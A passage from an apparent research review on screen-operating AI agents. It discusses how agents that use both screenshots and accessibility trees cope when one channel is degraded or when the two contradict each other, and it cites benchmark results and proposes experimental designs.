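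The test covered a standard set-of-marks agent and the paper's own agent, Probe to Act, which can inspect elements before it acts. Probe to Act can ask for a box around one list entry to check that the entry matches the screenshot, or select an area of the screenshot to see which entries lie inside it. If the list lacks an element, the agent can draw a box around it in the screenshot, and the software gives the box a number that the agent can click like any other.

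| Agent | Full list | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | Relative degradation at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-of-marks | 24.6% | 22.4% | 16.0% | 35% |
| Probe to Act without registration | 32.3% | 26.4% | 22.3% | 31% |
| Probe to Act | 32.9% | 31.0% | 27.1% | 18% |

The standard agent lost more than a third of its successes at the 30% level, even though its screenshot showed everything missing from the list. It could not select a deleted button because it had no number to return for it. An intact second channel is therefore of limited use if the agent can act only through the damaged one.

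Deleting 30% of the element list left 65% of successes. If every task had needed clicks on five different elements with no substitutes, only 0.7⁵ = 17% would have remained. Some tasks still succeeded because the agent could scroll, press keys or open an address directly, and many pages offer more than one way to do the same thing.

Registration shows the difference between gain and protection. It added 0.6 points with the full list, which a developer testing only on clean pages might reasonably dismiss as noise. It added 4.6 points with 10% of the elements deleted and 4.8 with 30% deleted. By the formula above, its protection at the 30% level is 10.0 − 5.8 = 4.2 points.

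That 4.2-point protection is less certain than the two gaps it comes from, because it combines the random error of four success rates. On 910 tasks, a gap of 4.8 points is a little over two standard errors, but the protection has a standard error of about three points if the runs were independent. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, though the similar result at 10% deletion makes a real effect more likely. If they took registration away from an agent already trained to use it, the comparison may exaggerate the tool's value, since an agent trained without it might have learned other ways to cope.

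A two-channel agent with degraded input can also do worse than an agent with one intact channel. At 30% deletion, the standard agent scored 16.0%, below the 18.5% the same model scored with plain screenshots, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. If success falls linearly between the two deletion levels, the element list stops helping when roughly a fifth of the elements are missing.

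That threshold doesn't apply to missing names, which are a milder fault, because an unnamed element is still in the tree and an agent can select it by number. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* recommends recovering the meaning of such elements from pixels as a complement to the tree. A screenshot can then help even an agent that acts only through the list, because the agent already has the element's number and needs to learn what the element does.

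In RealGUINoise, agents that chose from a list also lost more under visual noise than agents that clicked coordinates. But those agents differed in many other ways, so *Probe to Act* is better evidence that the way an agent acts matters. In that paper, Li and colleagues did not run an agent with only the text list, so their results don't show how much the screenshot protected the standard agent. They also didn't damage the screenshot while leaving the list intact, which would test the more common hope that a tree can make up for small images.

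### When the channels disagree

Deleting an element leaves one channel silent, but channels can also contradict each other. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) presents a test of whether agents rely on the pixels or on the page's structure. Some of its conflicts come from live pages. A program searched 38 websites for three kinds:

- the hidden label that a screen reader would speak differs from the visible one;
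- the text of a tooltip differs from the visible text;
- the software captures the page's code, and then a clock, ticker or counter changes before it takes the screenshot.

The test also includes artificial conflicts, made by editing the structure according to fixed rules. Most fall within the range of severity found on the live pages, and the typical one is slightly more obvious than the typical natural conflict. A model that misses the artificial conflicts would therefore probably miss many of the natural ones too.

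Two annotators checked the cases using only the screenshots, not the structure. This makes the right answer clear, but a model that always relied on the screenshot would get every case right. The test is therefore better at detecting over-reliance on the structure than good judgement.

When channels disagree, which one an agent should trust depends on the kind of fact. A screenshot is better for checking whether a dialog covers a button, because the tree may list the button either way. For a 22-character account number in small print, the agent should use the tree, which holds the exact characters. With a ticker, the later capture is right, whichever channel it came from. If a button is labelled "Archive" on screen and "Delete" in the code, neither channel is certain to match what the button does, and it is safest to look for a third source or ask the user.

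Benchmarks for multimodal models, which answer questions about combinations of text, pictures and sound, already vary channels more systematically. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) starts with a picture, a sound and a text about the same thing, and tests all eight combinations of keeping each one or replacing it with material about something else. Human annotators judged refusing to answer to be right in at most 4% of cases when one channel was still original, and in about 98% when all three were replaced.

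*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests damage that is closer to ordinary faults. It degrades the content within one, two or all three channels of the same example, for instance by deleting words, covering part of the image or muting a stretch of sound. Both benchmarks keep the question fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the channels. Neither tests an agent that acts over many steps and can look again.

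### Two channels always, or the second on request

*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes two ways of combining the accessibility tree with the screenshot. A tool called CUA Driver returns both at every step. The paper's own system returns the tree, marks unavailable information, and lets the model request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. *Tactile* (2026) uses the channels in a fixed order, starting with accessibility data, then text found on the screen by OCR, and then the image itself.

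Requesting the second channel only when needed saves tokens, but the model has to realise that it needs it. A marked gap can prompt a request, but a wrong label gives the model no reason to make one. In the checkbox example, an agent that reads only the tree errs in 10% of cases and can't tell which ones. An agent that always receives both channels sees them disagree in 18% of cases and can check those.

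In *Probe to Act*, the agent receives both channels at every step and requests a closer comparison only for elements it is unsure about. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B made about five such comparisons per task. It took 244 seconds per task instead of 203, but needed 11 browser actions instead of 16.

The model needed training to benefit from the new tools. When Li and colleagues only explained the tools in its instructions, its success rate fell from 24.6% to 18.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 54.1% to 61.2% with instructions alone, although it did worse on the forum tasks. Only capable or specially trained models seem to gain from being able to compare their channels.

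### The missing experiment

Few whole-task experiments appear to measure directly whether an extra channel protects an agent. A full design for a screen agent would run the same tasks with the screenshot alone, the tree alone and both. It would test each version on clean input, a degraded screenshot, a degraded tree and both faults together, for a total of 12 conditions. A thirteenth, repeating one clean condition, would show how many outcomes change by chance. The agent should be able to click by coordinates as well as by number in every condition, so that a damaged list doesn't also prevent it from acting.

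Such experiments may be scarce partly because they need many tasks. Protection is the difference between two losses, so measuring it takes about twice as many tasks as a comparison on clean input does for the same precision. With success rates near 50% and independent runs, a study needs about 390 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain on clean input, and about 780 to detect 10 points of protection. OSWorld has 369 tasks and VisualWebArena has 910. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce the number needed by an amount that depends on how consistently the agent behaves.

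The recorded runs would also have to show which channel the agent followed when the two disagreed. Success alone doesn't show this, because an agent may follow the wrong channel and recover, or follow the right one and fail later. For example, the researchers could swap the names of two buttons in a degraded tree while both stay legible in the screenshot. The agent's first click would show which channel it followed.
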